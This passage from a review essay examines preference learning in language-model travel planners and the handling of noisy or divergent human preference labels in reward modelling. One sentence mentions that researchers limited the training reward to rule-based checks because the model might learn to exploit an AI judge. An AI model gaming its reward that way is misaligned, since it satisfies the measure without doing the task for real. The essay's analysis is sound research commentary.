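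A traveller may say that cost matters most, then reject the cheapest trip because it leaves at four in the morning. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) makes the general point that stated preferences leave out trade-offs that concrete options reveal, and compares showing people plans with asking them about their preferences. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) lets people set limits as they go. A hard limit might be arriving by noon, and a soft one spending less than £200. Its tests included a user study and a case study of radiotherapy for cervical cancer.

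## Preferences in plans made by language models

The planners in the previous section asked questions in a fixed form, such as whether a flight was worth more than 60. A language model can instead take a request in ordinary words, such as "four days in Kyoto with my parents, nothing too rushed". This is easier for the traveller, but the model has to work out what the words imply. Four days is a *hard constraint*, which every acceptable plan must meet, while "nothing too rushed" is a preference. The request doesn't mention the budget, early starts or long flights of stairs, so the model has to guess or ask about them.

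Most people leave many of their preferences unstated when they ask for a plan. Qu and colleagues examined over 300,000 requests made to Trip.com's planning service in one month. In 39.3% of them, the user gave only the destinations and the length of the trip. Another 38.3% were free-form, and only 22.4% used the service's detailed checklist.

A planner that treats preferences as hard constraints can fail to find any plan. In two tested systems, a language model translates the request into formal constraints and a conventional solver looks for a plan that meets them. On free-form requests, the systems produced a correctly formed plan only 13% and 2% of the time, mainly because they treated vague wishes as hard constraints.

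### How experts' choices set the weights in TripScore

Qu and colleagues' score, TripScore, gives −3 points to a plan that fails a format check, for example by including a hotel that isn't in the database. A plan that passes those checks but breaks common sense, for example by visiting a museum when it is closed, gets 0. Every other plan gets 2 points, plus up to 1 point for general quality and a further amount for fitting the traveller's wishes, so an unworkable plan can never outscore a workable one.

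General quality is a weighted average of seven measures, such as sensible pacing and staying in one hotel per city. The researchers set the weights using judgments from professional trip designers. Three language models wrote plans for 3,000 requests, which yielded 1,468 pairs in which both plans passed the checks. Three designers who knew the destination judged each pair, and could also say that neither plan was good enough. The researchers then tried many combinations of 13 weights and kept the one that matched the majority's choice on the most pairs.

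Pacing (worth up to 0.25 points) and grouping nearby sights together received the largest weights, and famous landmarks (up to 0.04) the smallest. Fulfilling a free-form request is worth up to 1.4 points. The researchers had added preferences from a fixed list, such as a relaxed pace or a low budget, to the minimal requests, and meeting all of these is worth only 0.1. Perhaps the experts cared more about a well-organised trip, or perhaps both plans usually met these preferences about equally well, in which case one could learn little from the experts' choices about how much the preferences mattered to them.

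The final score matched the experts' majority on 60.29% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A Bradley–Terry model with the same 13 features matched it on 58.20%. Individual experts agreed with each other 71.69% of the time, including "neither" answers. Qu and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for the experts' inconsistency, the score is about 82% as reliable as an expert. This is probably too high, because they treat the majority vote of three experts as if it were as noisy as one expert's answer.

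### Training and deployment

The researchers used the score to train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate about 2,100 plans by GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model. It then wrote eight plans for each request, and the researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to make plans like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For this step they used only the parts of the score that fixed rules can calculate, because the model might have learned to exploit an AI judge. The reward therefore excluded landmarks, the variety of attractions and the fulfilment of free-form requests.

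Experts then compared the smaller model's plans with GPT-5.4's. The table includes only pairs in which both plans were workable and all three experts agreed.

| Training of the smaller model | GPT-5.4 preferred, minimal requests | GPT-5.4 preferred, free-form requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| Imitation of GPT-5.4 | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| Imitation, then training on its own best plans | 50.4% | 56.1% |
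| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 47.7% | 51.3% |

These comparisons partly address the concern that the training methods had been judged only by the score they were designed to raise. After reinforcement learning, the experts had no significant preference for either model. But most of the improvement came from imitation, and each row is based on a single training run.

The improvement on free-form requests is surprising because the training reward did not depend on the content of those requests. The researchers also ranked all the planning systems by the rules alone, and this ranking was essentially unrelated to the full TripScore ranking on free-form requests. They suggest that learning to make workable plans prepares a model to meet subtler wishes.

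Trip.com then tested the trained model on its users, with about 540,000 itineraries in total. Users accepted 16.1% of its plans, compared with 7.35% from the commercial model the service had used before. The company has since switched entirely to the trained model. This is unusually good evidence, because the people choosing were planning their own trips. However, the test compared two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the experts' comparisons contributed. Users also accepted the plans before travelling, and may have changed their minds during the trip.

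### Profiles, past behaviour and dialogue

TripScore's weights reflect what experts prefer on average. To suit a particular traveller, a planner needs information about that person, and researchers have tried three sources.

The simplest preference model is a written profile. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate how well plans matched a traveller's profile and request. Plans based on the request alone averaged 40%, and plans based on both averaged 87%. In one example, a trip to Chicago full of galleries and Italian restaurants got full marks for a data analyst whose profile says they paint, visit galleries and cook Italian food. This shows that the planner used the profile, but not that the traveller would like the plan, since someone who cooks Italian food at home might want to eat something else on holiday.

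Learning preferences from past behaviour requires no extra effort from the traveller. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gave planners a record of about 40 earlier actions, such as clicking on, saving or booking a restaurant. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4.1 met every requirement only 0.5% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained for the task did so 5.0% of the time. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones would probably do better. Misread preferences were only part of the problem, since just 3.1% of GPT-4.1's plans for these tasks passed all the common-sense checks.

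The same study compared behaviour records with asking questions. Without a record, an eight-billion-parameter planner needed about two rounds of questions on easy tasks, three on medium ones and five on hard ones to match its performance with a record. A record could therefore spare people several questions, but even with a record, the planner met every requirement only about 5% of the time.

Dialogue lets travellers correct a model's wrong guesses and change their minds. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 153 conversations and also gave each model a profile. At every turn, the model had to decide whether to write a plan, ask a question or explain that no plan was possible. For example, if the traveller says "change the restaurant" without naming a day or a meal, the model should ask a question.

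Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, chose the right kind of response 85% of the time, but 77% at the turn where the request was unclear and the model should have asked a question. In conversations where the traveller's needs kept changing, its score for following earlier wishes had fallen to 0.71 by the fourth turn.

The models were better at following explicit instructions than at making trips comfortable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 for hard constraints but only 0.39 for comfort and pace, and 99% of its valid plans had some problem with pace, such as too little rest. No model scored above 0.66 for the preferences in the profile. These results depend on the exact limits used in scoring, which Chen and colleagues chose themselves, although they took the general categories from research on tourism. For example, if a traveller wants a relaxed trip, a plan gets full marks on one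 check if no day has more than three attractions, half marks if the busiest day has four and none if it has five.

Past bookings may suggest that someone likes quiet hotels, but not that they are bringing a toddler this time. A sensible planner would probably start from a profile or past bookings and ask only about what is new about the trip. The Trip+ results suggest that the models would then struggle mainly to recognise when to ask and to remember the answer.

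### When travellers disagree

Most people travel with others, whose wishes may conflict. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 650 tasks in which a planner talks to a simulated group of two to six people. Each traveller has a hidden list of things they must have, prefer, want to avoid or reject. The planner has to discover these by asking, and can request a compromise or split the group for part of the trip.

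A plan gains or loses 2 points for each strong wish it meets or violates, and 1 point for each weaker one. *Group utility* is the average number of points per traveller, after a small penalty for splitting up. *Group fairness* is the score of the least satisfied traveller as a percentage of the most satisfied traveller's score. The two can favour different plans:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Group utility | Group fairness |
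| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 17% |
| Plan 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 75% |

Adding up points avoids the cycles that majority votes can produce, but it assumes that a "must" matters as much to Ana as to Chloe. The penalty for splitting up is also a judgement. If Ana must see a museum that Ben rejects, going together gains 2 points and loses 2. Splitting into two groups lets Ana go without Ben and loses the group 1 point in total, so it scores higher, but a family that sees each other twice a year might still prefer to stay together.

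DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest group utility and discovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, while none of the other eight models discovered more than 31%. Even with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the least satisfied traveller got only about 54% as many points as the most satisfied, and no other model did better. At most 12% of any model's plans passed all nine checks of physical feasibility. Much of the difficulty in satisfying a group therefore seems to be finding out what its members want and planning a feasible trip, even before fairness is considered.

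### Revising a plan

Plans also have to change when something goes wrong. If a restaurant is full, the replacement should still suit a vegetarian and leave time for the museum. *PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 tasks from 12 areas of everyday life. The models had to infer each user's preferences from 15 to 25 short past conversations, write a plan, carry it out with software tools and revise it after every step.

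| Average of 15 models | First plan | Revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respected the user's preferences | 51.5% | 18.8% |
| Was a sound plan | 48.1% | 10.1% |
| Both | 31.9% | 7.0% |

The fall is partly due to how the researchers counted successes. Each task has only one first plan, but a model passes on revisions only if it gets every revision in the task right. If a model got 60% of revisions right and a task needed five, it would pass about 8% of the time, assuming the successes were independent. The models may therefore be much better at a single revision than the table suggests.

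The models applied preferences well in individual actions, such as choosing the right search options, and passed this part of the test 77.5% of the time. Efforts to help them remember preferences had mixed effects. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept a user profile and updated it after each step, its joint score for revisions rose from 6% to 22%, but its score for individual actions fell from 91% to 71%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a simple instruction to remember the user's preferences improved revisions more than any of the memory systems did, but also made individual actions worse.

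The feedback in these tasks came from software tools and consisted of clear facts, such as a restaurant being full. Feedback from a dissatisfied user can be harder to interpret, since "this feels a bit much" could refer to the cost, the walking or the number of museums.

### AI judges and simulated travellers

In these studies, language models often judged the plans or played the travellers. Several studies compared AI judges with people, in different ways. *GroupTravelBench*, by Cheng and colleagues, reports that its AI judge's scores were in line with people's preferences in a sample of 100 conversations. The table gives figures from three other studies.

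| Study | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nimasha and colleagues | Three people rated how well 100 plans fitted a profile and request | Average weighted kappa of 0.82 with GPT-4o |
| Qu and colleagues | Experts chose the better of two workable plans | The best AI judge agreed with the majority on 60.1% of pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | People checked the scores and reasons that AI judges gave for 50 itineraries | 93.0% were consistent with the itinerary and the scoring guide |

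Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.82 is high. But the researchers had deliberately varied how personalised the 100 plans were, which made many of them easy to tell apart. The pairs in the TripScore study were harder to judge because both plans were workable, and even the experts often disagreed. AI judges are probably reliable for checking whether a plan reflects a profile, but much less reliable for choosing between two decent plans.

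The increase from 40% to 87% with a profile therefore probably reflects a real improvement in fit. But the three human judges were also reading about someone other than themselves, and Nimasha and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that travellers would be more satisfied.

The 93.0% result from the check in the Trip+ study is weaker evidence than it appears, because people reviewed scores that the AI judges had already explained instead of giving their own. Someone who has just read a plausible reason for a score may accept the score too readily. The four AI judges' rankings of the 18 models correlated at 0.65 on average, and the models' final scores for the simulated traveller's experience all fell between 0.48 and 0.52. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model plans the most enjoyable trip. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 3 out of 5, which for physical comfort means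 "acceptable but visibly tiring". The finding that the plans were exhausting therefore depends more on the counts of crowded days and missing breaks than on these scores.

Different automatic measures can also give very different results for the same plans. In the *Behavior2Trip* tests, the trained model met every requirement on 5.0% of hard tasks, but passed 74.3% of them according to a more lenient AI judge. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' plans with real itineraries from travel agencies. According to two AI judges, o1-mini beat the real itinerary 23% of the time and GPT-4o 13%. According to a reward model, the rates were 12% for o1-mini and 22% for GPT-4o.

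The researchers trained that reward model on assumed preferences, without asking anyone to compare plans. A language model wrote a request to fit each real itinerary, and the researchers assumed that this itinerary suited the request better than one paired with a similar request. The reward model therefore learned to match requests with their original itineraries, although a traveller might have preferred the other one. The study's main result, that fewer than 10% of the language models' plans reached human level, depends on these assumed preferences.

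Another problem is that simulated travellers behave according to the researchers' assumptions. *Behavior2Trip* used a language model to simulate users clicking on and booking places. Some clicks were random browsing, but every booking matched the user's preferences. Real people also book places because they are cheap, available or chosen by a partner, so their records would be harder to interpret.

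In *GroupTravelBench*, the simulated travellers could state their preferences only when the planner addressed them or one of their strong wishes was violated. This makes the benchmark a good test of how well a planner asks questions, but many real groups would say more without being asked. A smaller DeepSeek model played all the travellers, which may have helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro get more information from them than its competitors did. Cheng and colleagues could test this by repeating the conversations with travellers played by another company's model or by people.

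## Errors and disagreement in human judgements

Suppose a rater picks the shorter of two answers, while the other raters favour the longer one. The recorded comparison does not show why. She may have pressed the wrong key. She may have found the choice difficult, and would pick the longer answer tomorrow. She may consistently prefer short answers. Or she may have judged readability when the designer wanted to know which answer was more complete.

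| Explanation | How to detect it | Do more judgements help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | Include pairs with an obvious answer | Yes, slips average out |
| Inconsistency over time | Ask the same question again some days later | Yes, unless the answers drift in one direction |
| Stable difference between people | Check whether people repeat choices that others reject | They measure the split but do not remove it |
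| Different standard | Ask for reasons, or compare the choices with a known reward | No |

### Slips

Slips are hard to count because few pairs have an answer that nobody would dispute, so researchers usually add attention checks, questions with an obvious answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot answers to queries they had earlier sent to ChatGPT. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements, about 16%, because a pair was incomplete or a rater failed an attention check or behaved oddly. The 16% is not an error rate, because it includes incomplete pairs and the researchers do not give separate figures for each reason.

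Other error rates are no more precise. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model that people answer at random 10% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues reported an error rate of 5% to 10% for Atari games, but they counted any judgement that departed from the game score as a mistake, even if the departure was deliberate.

### Asking the same person twice

The memory study also measured how often people repeat their choices. For each query, a language model wrote one answer with access to notes about the person's life and tastes, and another without them. The person said which answer they would rather receive, and whether it was "much" or "slightly" better. Three days later, ten people judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

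| First answer | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With so few judgements, the overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some people who did not repeat their choice may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

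A simple model shows what a rate of 68% would mean. Suppose each person has a stable preference on every pair, and each answer matches it with probability *p*, independently of the last. Two answers agree if both match the preference or neither does, so the repeat rate is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

This equals 68% when *p* is 80%. Even a model that knew everyone's stable preferences would then predict only 80% of their recorded choices. For the strong preferences alone, the limit would be about 85%.

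How consistently people repeat their own answers gives a baseline for judging reward models. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not been trained on. This is close to the baseline, since people's answers three days later predicted their first answers only 73.9% of the time.

### Agreement between people

The simplest agreement statistic is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each mark 90% of drives as safe, they will agree 82% of the time even if they choose at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

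κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these raters agree on 85% of drives, κ is only 0.17. If each option in a comparison wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' raters would give a κ of 0.46.

Researchers can't tell from either statistic why people disagree unless they also know how often people give the same answer when a question is repeated. In the simple model above, two people with identical preferences would agree on 68% of pairs, the same rate at which each agrees with their own earlier answers. If two people instead agreed on 60%, the model would imply that they prefer the same option in about 78% of pairs and opposite options in the rest. Few preference datasets include repeated questions, so this calculation is rarely possible.

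In the memory study, when the language model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used their notes 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9% of the time, and they called the rest equal. These totals could mean that some people like personal answers and others dislike them, or that everybody likes them for some queries and not for others.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites better evidence of stable differences between raters. In that research, models predicted the majority's judgements well but systematically mispredicted those of minority raters, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

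### Raters with a different standard

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report exceptionally noisy labels in human comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the task's reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another.

But random mistakes cannot easily explain why raters contradicted the reward 60% of the time, since a rater who tossed a coin would contradict it only half the time. Unless the dataset is small enough for the difference to be chance, the raters must have been responding to something that went against the reward. They may have cared about how the movement looked, or about where it was leading, which the reward within a short clip leaves out.

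The results of training also suggest that the labels contained useful information. When Yang and colleagues flipped simulated comparisons at random in a different task, every method they tested performed worse as the error rate approached 50%. Yet policies trained on the two human datasets scored 70 and 89, similar to or better than the 76 and 75 of an earlier method. The labels may explain only part of these scores, because training for this task seems to have included some imitation of recorded actions.

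*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer reason for such contradictions. Five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window. The task's reward measured how close the hand was to the handle and how close the handle was to its target position, but not how gracefully the arm moved. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with less reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They did this even though the screen showed each clip's total reward. Cao and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

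Whether "noise" is the right word depends on what the model is supposed to learn. The term can mean a departure from a known reward or from the rater's own stable preference. A volunteer who consistently dislikes a robot's clumsy movements departs only from the reward. Such answers are unhelpful if the designer cares only whether the window opens, but they aren't random, and collecting more of them will reinforce the same preference in the model. If the robot is going to work in people's homes, the volunteers may be right and the reward incomplete, and calling their answers noise ignores that possibility.

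### Why mistakes on similar pairs are different

Random flips affect easy and hard comparisons alike. People probably make more mistakes when two options are similar, and these mistakes do different damage.

Suppose half the pairs have a true score gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose the better option 55% of the time in the close pairs and 98% in the obvious ones. The table shows the gaps that researchers would estimate from unlimited data if 10% of all answers were flipped.

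| | Close pairs | Obvious pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True gap | 0.2 | 4 |
| Flips spread evenly | 0.16 | 2.05 |
| All flips in close pairs (20% of them) | 0.12 | 4 |

Flipped labels spread evenly across all pairs cut the large score gap nearly in half, because the model has to fit cases where raters rejected an obviously better option. Flips confined to close pairs don't change the large gap, and they change the small one by less than a tenth of a point.

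Mistakes on close pairs are more serious when they mostly go in one direction. If raters choose the worse option more than half the time, the model learns the wrong order, and more data makes it more confident in that order. This could happen if the detail that decides the comparison is hard to see.

Flipped labels are harder to find when the two options are close in quality. A common way to filter errors is to treat answers as suspect when the reward model gives them a low probability. This can catch flips on obvious pairs, but it tends to miss flips on close pairs, because the model gives them about the same probability as correct answers.

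Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several patterns of error with simulated raters. They trained three simulated robots with RIME, which has a filter of this kind. The table shows average final scores when 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Where the errors fell | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
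| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly on similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips the reward model scored almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On clips that met both descriptions | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Errors on similar clips did less harm than random errors for the walker but more for the other two robots. Scores varied widely between the five runs in each setting, so the smaller differences mean little. When only 10% of answers were wrong, errors on similar clips led to lower scores than random errors 83% of the time. One reason may be that the simulated rater reversed every comparison it selected as nearly equal, so it was consistently wrong about them. RIME's filter did not help reliably. For the cheetah, RIME performed best in only 6% of cases, although the competing methods had no filter.

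An AI judge's errors proved harmless in one task. Li and colleagues asked a small vision-language model, which can interpret images, to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. It was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on pairs that looked alike. An agent trained on its answers scored −201, while one trained with random errors at the same rate scored −2,237. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal, agents trained with either kind of error failed.

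An error rate alone is a poor guide to a dataset's quality. A developer also needs to know which pairs the errors affect and whether they favour one side.

### Estimating reliability and preferences together

If several people judge the same pairs, researchers can try to work out who is reliable without knowing the right answers. Reliable raters tend to give the true answer, and the true answer is probably the one that reliable raters give. Although this reasoning is circular, Dawid and Skene published a workable way to estimate both the raters' reliability and the true answers in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*.

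They assume that every pair has one true verdict, which is that A is better, that B is better or that they are equal. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Give each possible verdict on each pair a starting probability, such as its share of the votes.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each answer when each verdict is true. This makes a table of nine probabilities.
3. Recalculate the probability of each verdict. Multiply how common that verdict is overall by the chance that each rater would have given their actual answer if it were true, then scale the results to add up to 1.
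4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A rater's reliability is the average chance that they give the true answer, taken over the three verdicts. Huang and colleagues drop pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie, and train the language model on the others. Pairs on which reliable raters agree get more weight. If *H* is the entropy of the verdict, with each rater's vote weighted by reliability, the version in their main comparison uses a weight of

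(1 + tanh(1 − *H*)) / 2

This is 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.5 for an even split.

The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. With DPO and an eight-billion-parameter model, the win rate on a test of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The simpler approach of removing the pairs that raters had felt least confident about reached 45.2%, about half the gain. The reliability scores should be interpreted cautiously. Most of the very low scores belonged to people who had judged only a few pairs, and a second dataset did not identify the raters, so the researchers grouped answers by their position in the data.

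Assuming that each comparison has one correct answer causes problems when raters want different things. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, one answer is more accurate and all five raters pick it. In the other 40, the answers differ only in length. Three raters always pick the brief answer and two always pick the detailed one, though none of them is making a mistake. The table follows a simplified version of the procedure, which allows no ties and gives each rater a single reliability figure.

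| Round | Estimated chance that "brief" is right | Reliability of the three | Reliability of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 94% | 97% | 63% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 100% | 60% |

The procedure turns a three-to-two split into near certainty that brief answers are better. It estimates that the two raters in the minority are wrong in 40% of their judgements, although they were perfectly consistent. If they had disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, their estimated reliability would have fallen below 50%, and the procedure would have counted their votes for detailed answers as evidence for brief ones.

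The weighting reduces the effect only slightly. With these reliabilities, each disputed pair gets a weight of 0.57, about two-thirds that of a unanimous pair, and all 40 push the language model towards shorter responses.

Huang and colleagues say that they do not intend the estimated preference to force a single correct answer. But training uses only the most probable verdict, so it does force a single answer on disputed pairs. Their tests measured only one overall win rate, so they could not reveal any harm to a minority. A developer could repeat some questions to raters who seem unreliable, because a careless rater will often change their answer, while one who prefers detail will repeat it.

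### One shared model or many

If disagreement reflects real differences between people, one response is to stop fitting a single model for everybody. Gârbacea makes the strongest case for this. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with caveats, a shared model will favour direct answers and consistently fail the 40%. The problem grows with the number of traits. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of three unrelated traits, only about 22% are in the majority on all three. More data from the same population will not help, because the shared model already describes the average accurately. The raters are also disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated, so many users differ from the people whose average preferences the model learned.

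The best argument for a shared model is that it can average out mistakes in people's answers over thousands of people. If people's answers match their stable preferences 80% of the time, the answers to five questions about a single trait will indicate the wrong preference about 6% of the time. Learning twenty traits this way would take 100 questions and still produce about one mistake. A shared model is also easier to check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States, and that doing this for a separate policy for each patient would be very costly.

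Personal models also carry risks when they work well. A model that can predict what persuades someone can manipulate them, and one that always gives people what they like may confirm their mistakes. If every user has a different system, auditors cannot easily generalise about how the systems behave. Gârbacea accepts these risks and proposes that developers personalise style, length and technical level, take special care with sensitive topics, and keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

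*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that both sides can use. The study used 2,830 questions from different users, along with criteria for what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. On a five-point scale for meeting the criteria, human checkers gave the first kind more than 4.8 and the second less than 1.5.

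None of the 17 general models chose the better answer more than 75.94% of the time in any of three subject areas. This supports personalisation, since even the best model chose the answer the user would not have preferred in about a quarter of cases. But the general models achieved most of their accuracy without any information about the user, and five models designed for personalisation did worse, with accuracies from 49% to 68%. Adding users' past questions directly to the prompt made the general models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

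The test is hard to interpret because the users did not choose between the answers themselves, and the answers that did not meet the users' criteria were also slightly worse in general. Those answers scored 4.3 to 4.7 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, while the others scored at least 4.9. A general model could therefore pick many of the right answers by their overall quality, without considering the user. The personalised models were also at a disadvantage, because they were relatively small and some were designed to learn from several questions per user, while the benchmark has only one. The results show that current methods are poor at inferring what individuals want, but they do not establish that personalisation does not work.

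Two compromises are meant to keep the advantages of shared data. In one, Kim and colleagues sort people into a fixed number of groups and fit one reward model to each. The program assigns each person to the group whose model best explains their answers, refits the models and repeats. Each model also learns a little from people in other groups, so that a small group's model does not overfit. In the earlier example, two groups would be enough, one for raters who like brevity and one for those who like detail. In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy labels, this method worked better than either a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

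In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) instead keep one reward model and show it a few example comparisons whenever they use it. The model estimates which answer fits the examples and how much confidence they justify. Its training objective discourages overconfidence. With the standard settings, the ideal prediction for the preferred answer is 67% after one example and 94% after sixteen. More examples raised accuracy on a general test of reward models from 60.5% to 70.8%. This result shows that examples can steer a model, but not that the model learned the tastes of particular people.

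For most chat assistants, a shared preference model with a few adjustable traits seems a more sensible starting point than separate models for groups or individuals. Each person's judgements are too inconsistent to support a detailed model of that person, but a few questions can establish whether someone wants short answers. The case for separate models is stronger when people disagree about what a good result is, as travellers on the same trip often do.

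### Preferences formed by the question

All of these methods treat a preference as existing before anyone asks about it. But a person who has never thought about whether a chatbot should mention their job may form an opinion only when they see two answers. The wording, the instructions and the other option can all influence that opinion. In the delivery game described earlier, rewording the question changed people's choices, although the game's rewards stayed the same.

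If so, some of the inconsistency in the memory study may come from people working out a new answer three days later, with different considerations in mind, rather than from error around a fixed preference. Averaging many such answers gives a stable number, but it describes how people respond to that particular question.

Gârbacea discusses the instability of preferences as an objection to personalisation and replies that some are more stable than others. In this account, people's preferred style of communication and level of expertise change slowly, while their tolerance for risk or detail may depend on the task's urgency. This is plausible, and asking people the same questions repeatedly could test it, but the existing repeat data are too sparse to distinguish stable preferences from changeable ones.

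Collecting preferences therefore resembles designing a survey. Survey researchers test different wordings on random halves of a sample, vary the order of the options and let people say they do not know. They also consider who is answering and which questions they left out. Researchers who collect preferences make the same choices, though often with less scrutiny. Cao and colleagues asked volunteers to avoid ties and showed them each clip's reward, and either could have changed the answers. Participants in the memory study judged which answer they preferred overall, and their instructions did not suggest that personal answers were better. But each person saw only 15 of 100 candidate pairs, chosen because the notes had changed the answer a lot. The finding that people did not clearly prefer personal answers may not hold for ordinary queries, where the notes would often change the answer very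 little.
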